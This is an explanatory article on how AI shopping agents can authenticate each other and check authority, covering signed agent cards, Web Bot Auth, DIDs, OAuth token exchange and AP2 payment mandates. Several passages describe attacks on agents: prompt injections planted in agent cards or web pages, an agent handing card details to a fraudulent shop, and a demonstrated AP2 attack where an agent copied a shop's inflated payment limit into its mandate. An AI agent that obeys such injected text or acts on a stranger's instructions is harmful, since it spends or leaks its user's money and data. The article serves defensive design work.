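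It doesn't protect card payments, because an ordinary card number works on any site. In one of Meller's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a card number, security code and home address to dyson-official-clearance.shop to buy a vacuum cleaner at 80% off. Some banks issue card numbers that work at only one merchant or up to a set amount, which limits the loss if the shop is fraudulent. The agent still needs other evidence about the business to decide whether to buy there, and has to find it outside the shop's own pages.

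## How can two agents prove to each other who they are?

Northgate's certificate lets Dana's agent check which domain it has reached, but Northgate can't use the certificate to identify Dana's agent. The certificate also may not cover the sales agent, which could be running on a supplier's servers at another address. A challenge and response can authenticate both sides, but somebody first has to decide what an agent's key identifies.

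### When is it still the same agent?

A person keeps the same body when they change jobs or opinions, but an agent's owner can run many copies of it at once and quickly replace its model or rewrite its instructions. Otsuka and colleagues therefore distinguish several things that people mean by an agent's identity, including the trained model, the model set up with particular instructions and tools, and one running process on one machine.

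Suppose the sales agent signs with the same key all year. In March Northgate gives it a new model, in June somebody edits its prompt to make it push extended warranties, and in August a thief copies the key to another server. The signatures still verify after each change because they show only that the signer has the key. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a gap between "who holds the key" and "what code is running".

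Dana can usually ignore the new model. If Northgate stands by every price signed with its key, changing the model matters no more than changing a cashier. The theft is a problem. The June edit is also a problem if Dana trusts the agent because an auditor tested it in May.

Many organisations have not given each agent its own key. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that programs send to a service to log in. If five agents share a key, the service's logs can't show which one placed an order, and cancelling the key locks out all five.

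### Agent Cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents from different companies use to find each other and hand over tasks. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills, network addresses and accepted login methods. Northgate would publish its card at northgate.example/.well-known/agent-card.json.

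A client reads an agent's card before it has any other reason to trust the agent. AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to an open-source agent framework, warns that an attacker who replaces the card can send the client to a different server, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent doesn't have. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. An attacker can also put prompt injections in the card's descriptions, which the client passes to its model.

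Version 1.0 of A2A sets out how to sign a card:

1. Northgate's software rewrites the card in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that equal cards always produce identical bytes.
2. It signs those bytes and attaches the signature, along with the key's identifier and usually the web address of the public key.
3. Dana's harness puts the card it received into the same standard form, gets the public key and checks the signature.

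A forger can pass the check in step 3 by signing a false card with their own key and including that key's address. The harness should therefore accept only keys from an address it already connects with Northgate, such as one on northgate.example. The trust anchors are then the certification authorities that vouch for the domain.

If the harness downloads the card straight from northgate.example over a secure connection, the signature adds little. It is more useful when the card comes from a catalogue or is an old copy. Anyone can republish a genuine card, so the harness must also connect to the address in it and authenticate the server there.

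The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees A2A, says signed cards provide "cryptographic identity verification". Ghumare's more careful guide, on the foundation's own website, explains that a signature protects the card's contents, but the client still has to decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol by April 2026 and that some were using it in production. That figure doesn't show how many sign their cards. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately.

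### Mutual TLS and SPIFFE

In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the server also requests the client's certificate, and both sides sign a digest of the handshake.

The client needs a certificate from somebody the server trusts. Inside a company, the most developed way to issue one is SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each running program a name such as spiffe://northgate.example/sales-agent. SPIRE, the usual software for it, works roughly as follows:

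1. A new machine proves to the company's identity server what it is, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
2. When the sales agent starts and asks for an identity, SPIRE asks the machine's operating system which program is asking, and which user account and software package it runs under.
3. If the answers match a rule that an administrator wrote, the identity server issues a certificate, by default for one hour.
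4. The agent uses the certificate for mutual TLS, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires.

The agent doesn't need a stored password to get started, and a stolen certificate soon stops working. The certificates prevent one of Northgate's programs from posing as another, as when a compromised chatbot pretends to be the payment system. However, the trust anchor is Northgate's own identity server, which Dana's harness has no reason to accept. Two companies can exchange the root keys of their identity servers, but a shopper can't do that with every shop.

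Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE can establish which software package is running but not which model weights. *InterSAGE* proposes a fuller credential with separate signatures for the agent's developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. Someone who took over the operator's servers could not then claim that the agent had a different developer. So far this is a design without published performance tests.

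### Signed web requests

Websites have traditionally recognised bots by network address or by the User-Agent line in each request. Anyone can copy the User-Agent line, and agents that rent cloud servers often share addresses with many other customers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) defines Web Bot Auth, which replaces both identifiers with a signature. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

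Suppose a company at shopper.example runs Dana's agent. The agent's request for a page about televisions might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```
GET /televisions/55-inch HTTP/1.1
Host: northgate.example
Signature-Agent: shop="https://shopper.example"
Signature-Input: shop=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="shop");
    created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
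    keyid="Xq7T..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: shop=:k9Tz...:
```

- `Signature-Agent` is the address where the company publishes its public keys. Until Northgate's server has checked it, it is only a claim.
- `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers: the kind of request (GET), the site, the page and the Signature-Agent value. The two times, in seconds since 1970, make it valid for five minutes. The `keyid` is a digest of the public key.
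- `Signature` is the signature itself.

Northgate's server downloads the list of keys from a standard page on shopper.example, unless it already has it. It picks the key that matches the `keyid`, then checks the signature and the times. The certification authorities are again the trust anchors, because they vouch for the server that supplied the keys. The check stops a bot from using the name of a well-behaved agent. Shopper.example can change its keys without losing its reputation, since the address stays the same.

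Northgate still doesn't know whether the request comes from Dana or whether shopper.example is honest. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

A minimal signature also protects less than the one above. The draft lets an agent sign just the site's name and the Signature-Agent value, and recommends that signatures last no longer than 24 hours. Anyone who obtains such a request, perhaps from a proxy or a leaked log, can reuse the signature for any other request to the same site until it expires. For example, they could take the signature from a request to view a television and use it to order ten. To protect an order, the agent must also send and sign a digest of the order's contents. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

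Servers can make a subtler mistake by storing keys under the `keyid` alone. An attacker visits Northgate under the name attacker.example, so Northgate's server stores the attacker's key. The attacker then signs a new request with that key but gives shopper.example as the Signature-Agent. The server finds the stored key, verifies the signature, and attributes the attacker's actions to shopper.example. Shopper.example can't detect this, because the server never requested a key from it. The draft therefore requires servers to look up the address and key together.

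### Identifiers without a registrar

A decentralised identifier, or DID, is a name that an agent's owner creates from their own key pair without applying to anybody. Anyone can look up the name, often on a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain jointly), to find a document with the current public keys. A swindler can create a DID too, so the name alone shows only that the agent using it today has the same controller as the one that used it yesterday. To connect the DID with Northgate, the agent needs a verifiable credential, which is a claim about the DID's holder signed by an issuer that the other side trusts.

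Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and timed such a system in *AgentDID*. An agent's owner keeps an administrative key for changing the DID's document and gives the agent a separate key for daily use. If someone steals the agent's key, the owner can replace it and keep the same DID. Before issuing a credential, an issuer can test the agent's tools, run it on a benchmark and check its text for a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model.

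When two agents meet, the first sends a random number, and the second signs it together with its own credentials. The first agent looks up the second's decentralized identifier (DID) and checks the signature and the number. It also checks that each credential is unexpired, belongs to that DID and comes from an issuer on its list. A thief therefore can't use a stolen credential without the key of the agent it describes. The scheme relies on the blockchain and the list of issuers, so it still depends on authorities that somebody chose.

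Registering a DID took 15.4 seconds on a test network and would have cost about $0.88 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Checking an identity took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. With the system's further tests, the whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs ran it at once, so the rate rose from 0.07 to 3.25 exchanges per second. Fifty pairs is far fewer than the millions of agents that Xu and colleagues have in mind, and 13.5 seconds is a long time for an agent to wait when it only wants a price.

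The further tests are meant to check the other agent's condition. That agent has to summarise a text and use specified tools within a time limit, then send a signed digest of the conversation so far. This catches an agent that is overloaded or has lost its memory. It is much weaker against a dishonest agent, which could forward the task to a better agent and return the answer, or keep secret instructions outside the conversation. The security proof in *AgentDID* defines readiness by what an observer can see, so it doesn't rule out either trick.

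| Mechanism | Impersonation it stops | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Cards | A substituted card that redirects the client | In A2A since version 0.3 (July 2025), with exact signing rules since version 1.0 (March 2026), but optional |
| Mutual TLS with SPIFFE | One company program posing as another | Otsuka and colleagues rate it production-ready, and HashiCorp's Vault, a store for company secrets, supports it |
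| Web Bot Auth | A bot using another agent's name | IETF draft of September 2026, which expires in March 2027 unless renewed |
| DIDs with verifiable credentials | An agent presenting someone else's credentials | Web standards since 2022 (DIDs). AgentDID is a research prototype |

### Tying a key to running code

None of these mechanisms would reveal that the sales agent's prompt was edited in June. Attestation is meant to detect such changes by providing signed evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running.

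Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor computes a digest of the program as it loads, then signs the digest together with a random number from Dana's harness and a public key that the program has just made. The harness checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the digest with the digest of a version it accepts. It then uses the program's public key for the rest of the conversation, so an attacker can't pass along evidence from one machine and answer from another.

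Attestation stops a thief from using a copied agent key with different software, provided the harness requires it. It makes the processor's manufacturer a trust anchor, and someone must also have inspected the approved version of the software. If the sales agent sends its prompts to a model at another company, the digest may cover only the harness. A prompt injection leaves the digest unchanged because it alters only the program's input.

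Attackers can also target the processor. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted the secret keys behind such evidence using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a dishonest owner has.

Lin and colleagues replace the special processor with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. They treat a digest of the agent's program, C, as the agent's identity. The program runs on a simulated computer that records every step and turns the rules of the machine into equations. Only a correct run satisfies them all. From this record the agent computes a short proof π, and the other side evaluates

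Verify(vk, C, x, y, π)

where vk is a public checking key, x the public input and y the output. The check succeeds only if the program with digest C really produces y from x and some private input. A thief with the agent's key but a different program can't produce a valid π.

The proof is very slow to make. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, programs that ran for 9 to 19 milliseconds took 15 to 40 seconds to prove, roughly 1,700 to 2,600 times as long. Checking a proof took less than a tenth of a second. The programs finished too quickly to have included a language model's calculations, so the proofs appear to cover only the software around it. At the same ratio, a five-second program would need more than two hours of proving. Dana could use this method for a rare and valuable contract, but it would be too slow for buying a television.

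### Recognising an agent by what it does

Whether a visitor is an agent at all may matter more to a service than the agent's name. A simple script can hold a valid key and send thousands of junk requests at almost no cost. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) reverses the usual test for humans by asking visitors to show that a language model is involved.

The server draws random names and values, puts them into a story of 591 to 1,090 words and asks a question about it. The server can calculate the answer from the values, but the visitor has to understand the story to find it. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text that companies charge for). Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

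A script that succeeds 21% of the time will soon get through if it can keep trying. If the server required three correct answers in a row, and the answers were independent, that script's chance would fall to about 1%, while an average model's would still be about 90%. Honest agents would have to do three times as much work. Xu and Li acknowledge that an attacker could still use a cheap model to pass the test and a script for everything afterwards. The server must also keep its story templates secret, or somebody could write a script for them.

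Xu and Li also tried to recognise visitors from their browser details, timing, clicks and scrolling, without asking them anything. Four statistical classifiers sorted 600 shopping visits into humans, scripts and agents with an average accuracy of 95.8%. One classifier made no mistakes, but two others mistook 46 and 47 of the 360 script visits for agents. Only 24 of the 600 visits came from humans.

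Fingerprinting can also identify which product is visiting. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded visits to their own site by six agent systems, people and traditional web crawlers. One agent system, Browser Use, sent combinations of headers that a normal browser wouldn't. Claude's and Gemini's agents looked almost identical on the network but used the mouse and keyboard differently. A classifier using all these clues identified every type of visitor correctly, but it was much less reliable early in a visit. After three requests, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was just over 60%.

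These results come from small, controlled tests with a fixed set of products, and an update could change any of the clues. Xu and Li found that scripts and agents built on the same browser tool had identical network fingerprints. Fingerprints are therefore better for questioning a claimed identity than for proving one. If a visitor signs as shopper.example but behaves like a different product, Northgate might ask for more evidence.

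Ramil and colleagues propose recording each agent's behaviour to catch an owner who builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. But an honest upgrade could also be flagged, and a malicious model could avoid detection by behaving normally until a large order arrived.

### One party posing as many

Suppose Dana's agent asks ten other agents whether $700 is a fair price for the television, and nine say yes. Each has its own key and signs its answer correctly. If one swindler runs all nine, Dana's agent has heard from only two parties. This is a Sybil attack, and authentication doesn't prevent it, because none of the nine is pretending to be anyone else.

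John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed the problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He assumed a network whose members know each other only through messages, with no authority to vouch for them, and considered two ways they might tell whether several identities belong to one participant or to several.

Members could require every newcomer to do some work, such as solving a puzzle. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. An attacker with r times that participant's resources can therefore pass as r participants (rounded down), even when everyone takes the test at the same moment. If they take it at different times, one machine can pass as any number of participants by repeating the test.

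Members could instead admit anyone recommended by, say, three existing members. An attacker who gets three false identities admitted can then use them to recommend any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority these attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and close coordination.

Language models make the attack easier, since each false identity can now hold its own plausible conversation. Proof-of-Agentness does little to prevent it, because a thousand false agents could answer one challenge each with about 1.6 million tokens in total, which would cost less than $2 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Registering a thousand agents with AgentDID would cost about $880. Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing in Web Bot Auth stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another.

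A registry can make false identities more expensive by checking who owns each agent before listing it. Dana's agent could then count owners instead of agents, and the nine answers would count as one. Honest companies could still run any number of copies. The registry has to check owners carefully, because companies are also cheap to create. Ian Carroll's duplicate "Stripe, Inc" cost about $177, including its certificate. That is 200 times the price of a DID, but still a small expense for a swindler who expects to steal thousands.

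Many proposed registries don't check owners. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines a registry as a list of web addresses, each leading to a description of an agent, including details such as its purpose, contact address and expected rate of requests. Anyone can publish such a list on an ordinary web server or the code-sharing site GitHub. The draft warns that malicious parties may enter details that belong to others. It has no rules for admission, so how well a list limits Sybil attacks depends entirely on who runs it. A2A has no standard registry, and Ghumare advises companies with many agents to build or buy an index.

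### Who should run the registries?

A draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Booth and colleagues, proposes starting with existing standards for company logins and software identities, including SPIFFE. Companies can adopt these quickly, and an employer can check who owns each of its agents. But this approach doesn't cover strangers, and neither does the paper's first project. Otsuka and colleagues think the paper's direction is sound but say it lacks guidance on implementation. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

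Large internet companies can reach strangers more easily. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, already runs programmes that recognise verified bots and signed agents, so a website owner gets a vetted list without doing any work. But one company's refusal could shut an agent out of a large part of the web. Engineers from Cloudflare, Google and Amazon also wrote the two Web Bot Auth drafts, though the drafts let anyone publish keys or a registry and leave each website free to decide whom it admits. Website owners may not use that freedom, since their supplier's list is the easiest to choose.

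Ramil and colleagues argue against a central registrar because it suits lasting accounts with one owner and one address, not agents that people copy and retire at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other. A DID can name such agents, but it doesn't solve the Sybil problem, for the reasons Douceur gave, and AgentDID still needs trusted issuers. Blockchains also have drawbacks. *InterSAGE* moves away from its team's earlier blockchain design because of the delays, the fees and the need for every participant to share the same ledger.

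All of these schemes can threaten privacy. If Dana's agent used the same DID in every shop, the shops could compare records and reconstruct her purchases. Under Web Bot Auth, thousands of customers can share the address shopper.example, which hides Dana among them. But then Northgate can't use the signature to identify one abusive customer, so it may block them all.

Selective disclosure is a partial remedy. In IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for A2A, the issuer signs digests of an agent's details rather than the details, and the agent reveals only the details that a counterparty needs. Dana's agent could prove that it has permission to buy electronics without listing its other permissions. But shops could still recognise the agent by its key or by the issuer's signature, unless it used a new credential for each shop.

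People who run their own agents at home on freely available models are most at risk of exclusion, because they may have no company to register and no supplier to vouch for them. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's proposals for agent identity. Outright blocking still seems uncommon. Research cited by Kang and colleagues found it on only 2% of the 10,000 most popular websites.

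A registration fee high enough to deter a swindler from running a thousand agents could also keep out a student who wants to run only one. A registry could make the first agent free and charge for each additional one, but it would then have to know which agents belong to the same person, which privacy advocates would prefer it not to record.

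## How can an agent check on whose authority another party acts?

The sales agent on Northgate's website may have passed every check so far. Its key traces back to northgate.example, and Northgate runs the agent. But it has offered 20% off the television, and Northgate may allow it to offer only 10%. Dana's agent should confirm that the discount is authorised before paying, because a shop may refuse to honour a price that its agent had no right to offer. A customer can win that dispute later, but a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a discount waited more than a year before a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation in 2024.

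Northgate has the same problem in reverse. A signed request shows that an agent comes from shopper.example, but not that Dana asked for a television. In both cases, whoever has the authority can sign the particular offer or order, or can sign a grant that states what the agent may agree to.

### Acting as Dana or for Dana

The easiest way to let an agent use Dana's Northgate account is to give it the password, or a browser in which Dana has already logged in. Northgate then cannot tell the agent from Dana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. It contrasts impersonation with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and Northgate knows that the agent is acting for somebody else.

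Agents often impersonate their users, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards. When they do, the shop's logs record the agent's orders as if the user had placed them. If ten televisions arrive, neither Dana nor Northgate can tell from the logs who ordered them.

South finds that existing standards work well when one company controls both the agent and the services it uses, and the user is there to approve requests, but less well across companies or for tasks that continue after the user has left. South also finds no popular protocol for an agent that several people share. If Dana and Sam shared an agent, it would have no standard way to keep their permissions separate.

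### A token with two names in it

OAuth is the system behind buttons such as "Continue with Google". A program receives an access token, which lets it do certain things in somebody's account for a limited time, so it doesn't need the password. An authorisation server issues the tokens. With token exchange, a program can trade one token for another that suits its next step:

1. Dana's agent sends the server a token that represents Dana and another that identifies the agent. It also names the service it wants to use and the permissions it needs.
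2. The server checks both tokens and decides, under its own rules, whether this agent may act for Dana.
3. If so, the server issues and signs a new token.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.northgate.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.northgate.example",
  "exp": 1796465100,
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "order:create delivery:book",
  "act": { "sub": "https://shopper.example/agent-31" }
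}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it and when it expires. `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, `scope` lists the permissions, and `act` identifies the agent. If the agent had left out its own token in step 1, the new token would have named only Dana, as in impersonation.

The token shows Northgate's ordering service that its login server accepted this agent as acting for Dana, but not that Dana wanted a television, since "order:create" covers any order at any price. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more exact permissions. A thief who copies the token can use it until it expires, unless the login server has tied it to the agent's key.

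### Passing the work to a second agent

Suppose Dana's agent asks an agent at courier.example to book the delivery. Another exchange produces a token with these lines:

```
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "delivery:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://courier.example/agent-8",
    "act": { "sub": "https://shopper.example/agent-31" }
  }
```

The outer `act` field identifies the agent now doing the work, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed the work on. The standard requires services to decide what to allow based only on the token's main fields and the current agent, and it treats earlier agents as "informational only".

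The courier's agent has lost the permission to place orders, as it should. In a safe chain, each agent passes on only permissions it holds. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a program can request and receive more permissions than an agent earlier in the chain held. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that recording a chain of delegation doesn't by itself narrow it. Only the server's own rules would stop the courier's agent from getting "order:create" back.

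Some token formats have the narrowing built in. South describes two, macaroons and biscuits, which let the holder restrict a token further without contacting the server. A macaroon does this with a keyed digest, written MAC(key, text), which nobody can compute without the key. If Northgate's secret key is k, the calculation runs:

t₀ = MAC(k, "token 417, for Dana")

t₁ = MAC(t₀, "total at most $800")

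t₂ = MAC(t₁, "delivery booking only")

Northgate gives Dana's agent the first two lines of text and t₁. The agent adds the third line, computes t₂ and sends the courier's agent all three lines with t₂. The courier's agent can add restrictions, but it can't remove the third line, because that would require t₁, which it can't work out from t₂. When Northgate receives the token, it repeats the calculation from k and checks each line against the request. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, this works only if the verifier understands the restrictions.

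Such a token is harder to cancel. If Dana changes her mind after her agent has passed it on, the agents further down the chain may not find out, and South calls revocation "largely unsolved". Exchanged tokens have a similar weakness, since cancelling the original doesn't automatically cancel the new one. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a proposed design, checks every link for a valid signature, narrower permissions and revocation each time an agent uses the token, so the verifier needs current information about every link. A simpler precaution, which South recommends, is to limit how many times an agent can use a token, so a courier who keeps it can still make only one booking.

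### Chains that nobody checks

The server signs an exchanged token as a whole, but the earlier agents named in it don't sign their own steps. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an analysis sent to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026, describes how a dishonest agent could exploit this. During an exchange, the server checks that both tokens are genuine, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same job. The agent could therefore combine Dana's token with the token of an agent that has only worked for someone else, and the server would sign a record of a delegation that never happened.

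A false entry for an earlier agent matters because companies use these records in audits, even though services aren't supposed to rely on earlier agents. The false entry can also be the current agent, which services do rely on. The analysis is one person's work, written with the help of AI tools, and contains no report of an attack on a live system.

In the discussion that followed, Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services argued that each server has to decide for itself whether one agent may pass authority to another, and that chains of agents need a separate standard. Chiradeep (2026), who had raised the problem, agreed about the separate standard but replied that no mainstream server that they knew of checked the chains, because nobody had told its developers to do so.

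A token can already list the agents that may act for Dana, in a field called `may_act`. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a related draft, objected that an agent often doesn't know at the start which others it will need. The server could instead approve each new agent when it is needed. Chiradeep accepted this but warned that every step would have to wait for the server, and that an outage would stop all the agents.

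Otsuka and colleagues report that both NIST's project and industry guidelines treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption by companies. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose six versions of such a format in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The versions differ partly in how much of the chain later parties can see. Their June draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it.

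### From Dana's instruction to the payment

Payment protocols have gone further than general-purpose tokens in stating exactly what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does so with mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version released in April 2026, separates open mandates, which set limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, from closed mandates, which cover one particular cart. If Dana goes to bed after giving the order, the purchase runs like this:

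1. Dana's agent writes two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers one new 55-inch television, and the Payment Mandate allows up to $800 to any of three named shops. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen with no language model behind it, shows Dana the mandates. If she approves them, her own key or that of the company providing the agent signs them.
3. The agent fills a cart at Northgate. Northgate signs the cart, including the price of $560 after the discount.
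4. The agent writes a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for this cart and signs them with its own key. Both contain a digest of the signed cart.
5. A credential provider, such as Dana's digital wallet, receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks the signature from step 2, checks that the agent named there signed the closed mandate, and checks that $560 to Northgate is within the limits. It then issues a payment credential for this purchase.
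6. Northgate receives the credential and both Checkout Mandates. It makes the same kind of checks on the mandates and compares the digest with that of the cart it signed.
7. Northgate's payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this cart before taking the money. The shop and the payment side return signed receipts.

If Dana stays at the screen, she can approve the closed mandates herself, so no open ones are needed. Either way, AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking, even when a language model handles the conversation.

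AP2 lists checks for the shop, the wallet and the processor. Dana's harness should also check Northgate's signature on the cart before step 4. If Northgate has signed a price of $560, Dana's agent doesn't need to know how large a discount the sales agent was allowed to give. If the sales agent asks for a bank transfer outside the signed cart, Dana's agent has no commitment from Northgate and shouldn't pay.

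The digest ties the payment to the cart without revealing the cart's contents. Someone who sees the digest could still try to guess the contents by computing digests of likely carts and comparing them. The specification therefore requires a signature scheme with a random element, so that signing the same cart twice gives different digests.

Northgate still has to take some things on trust. If the provider's key signed the open mandates, Northgate is relying on shopper.example to have asked Dana. An agent could also use an open mandate for one television to buy two, from different shops, if nobody tracked its use. AP2 forbids this, but a hijacked agent may not obey, so the wallet has to keep a record of what it has already approved.

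AP2 leaves for later how shopping agents pass mandates to each other, so it has no equivalent of the courier's token. According to UCP, an online shopping protocol that works with AP2, the mandates apply only when both the shop and the agent's platform support them.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is a draft specification for similar evidence, also made of linked signed credentials. *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (Pico, 2026) describes a chain from the card issuer to the user to the agent. The bank that issued Dana's card is then a trust anchor for the claim that she authorised the agent. Such a chain doesn't show that the agent can be trusted, and Pico's article promotes a product meant to fill that gap.

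The two schemes may converge. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, will use both to develop its own specifications for payments by agents.

### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to attack AP2 v0.2 without breaking its cryptography. They listed 48 threats and rated eight high in at least one kind of installation. Since they found no complete public deployment, they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

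In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for at most $50. A dishonest shop claimed in its catalogue that the payment might need headroom of up to $80, and the shopping agent copied that figure into the open mandate. The agent also left out any restriction on who could receive the money. A second agent was supposed to catch such changes, but a prompt update had made it more lenient. The user saw the higher limit on the trusted surface, accepted the explanation and approved it. The shop then charged $80, and every signature was valid.

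The attack needed several failures at once, including a user who approved $80 after asking for $50. But it exposes a gap, because the signatures protect a mandate only after the agent has written it, and the agent may write it from text that the shop supplied. The same risk applies to South's suggestion that users approve a plain instruction and let software translate it into exact permissions. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum, reject any figure above the user's limit and refuse a mandate that doesn't restrict payees unless the user has expressly agreed to that.

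Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler could write there and had no way to check whose purpose the compiler was serving.

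An agent is easy to confuse in this way because forged instructions on a web page can reach the model together with Dana's. If those instructions lead the agent to buy a worthless warranty, it will send a valid token with the order. Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own authority, so that the compiler would have used the user's permission to write the user's file. An agent's harness could similarly attach to each request only the grant Dana gave for the current task. A hijacked agent might then still buy a bad television for $800, but it couldn't use Dana's permission to read her mail.

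Another of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations closely fits Hardy's description. A shop and a payment credentials provider shared a layer of tools. The provider accepted a request because it came over a trusted connection, without checking whether the sender had the right role, so a rival shop could get it to perform operations reserved for others. The proposed fix is for every request to carry a signature covering the caller's identity, its role and the transaction.

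Narrow grants can still be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. Dana may want both, but together they let a hijacked agent send her private documents to a stranger. To prevent that, the harness has to track what the agent has read, as Wang and colleagues' browser guard does with its labels.

### Which company is behind the offer?

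All the signatures in the purchase can be traced to a domain, a card or a login. If Dana has never heard of the shop, her agent may also want to know which company would be responsible for the order. A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies one organisation. Regulators introduced these codes after the 2008 financial crisis to identify the parties to a trade. Approved issuers check an applicant against official records, and the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) publishes the results in a free database.

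Dana's harness could look up a shop's code and find its legal name, address and registration number, and whether the company has kept the entry up to date. However, a swindler can copy the code from the same database and put it on a fake site. GLEIF therefore also has a signed version, the verifiable LEI:

1. GLEIF authorises an issuer and signs its credential.
2. The issuer checks the company and its representatives, then signs a credential for the company.
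3. The company can give people credentials for particular roles, either through the issuer or, for some roles, by itself.

The harness checks such a credential with the usual chain of signatures and a challenge, and GLEIF is the trust anchor. GLEIF first designed the role credentials for people such as directors, but the same signatures would work for a sales agent.

An LEI has the same limits as the registration number in an extended-validation certificate. An agent can use an LEI to tell apart two companies called Stripe, but it doesn't show that either is honest, and many honest small shops don't have one.

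Shops may want similar evidence about a new customer's agent. South describes KYAPay, a protocol that puts verified identity details and payment information in one signed token, so an agent can buy from a service where its user has no account.

Even a role credential may not show how large a discount the sales agent can give, because a job title doesn't usually include a price limit. For the television, the signed cart is enough. A credential showing who may commit the company would be more useful if Northgate's agent were negotiating a year's supply of televisions with a manufacturer it had never dealt with.

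## How can an agent tell its principal's instructions from text that imitates them?

Dana's agent decides what to buy and whom to pay by reading. Her order, Northgate's product page and a stranger's email all reach the model as text, and any of them could contain the sentence "send the payment to this account instead". The agent should follow that sentence if Dana wrote it, but treat it as information, and possibly a sign of fraud, if anyone else did.

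### Role labels

The harness keeps text from different sources in separate messages, each with a role:

- System messages contain standing instructions from the company that runs the agent.
- User messages contain what Dana types.
- Assistant messages contain what the model wrote earlier.
- Tool messages contain whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email.

Before the model runs, software joins these messages into one long sequence of tokens, with special tokens that mark where each message starts and which role it has. A well-built server doesn't let ordinary text produce the real markers, so a web page can only imitate them.

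The model, though, processes a marker as just another token. An operating system can stop one program from writing in another's memory, but nothing similar inside a language model stops a web page from influencing the output as strongly as Dana does. The page must have some influence, because the agent needs the price on it. Developers train the model to treat text after one marker as a command and text after another as information. That separation is only as good as the training, whereas a signature check rejects messages from anyone without the key, however well written they are.

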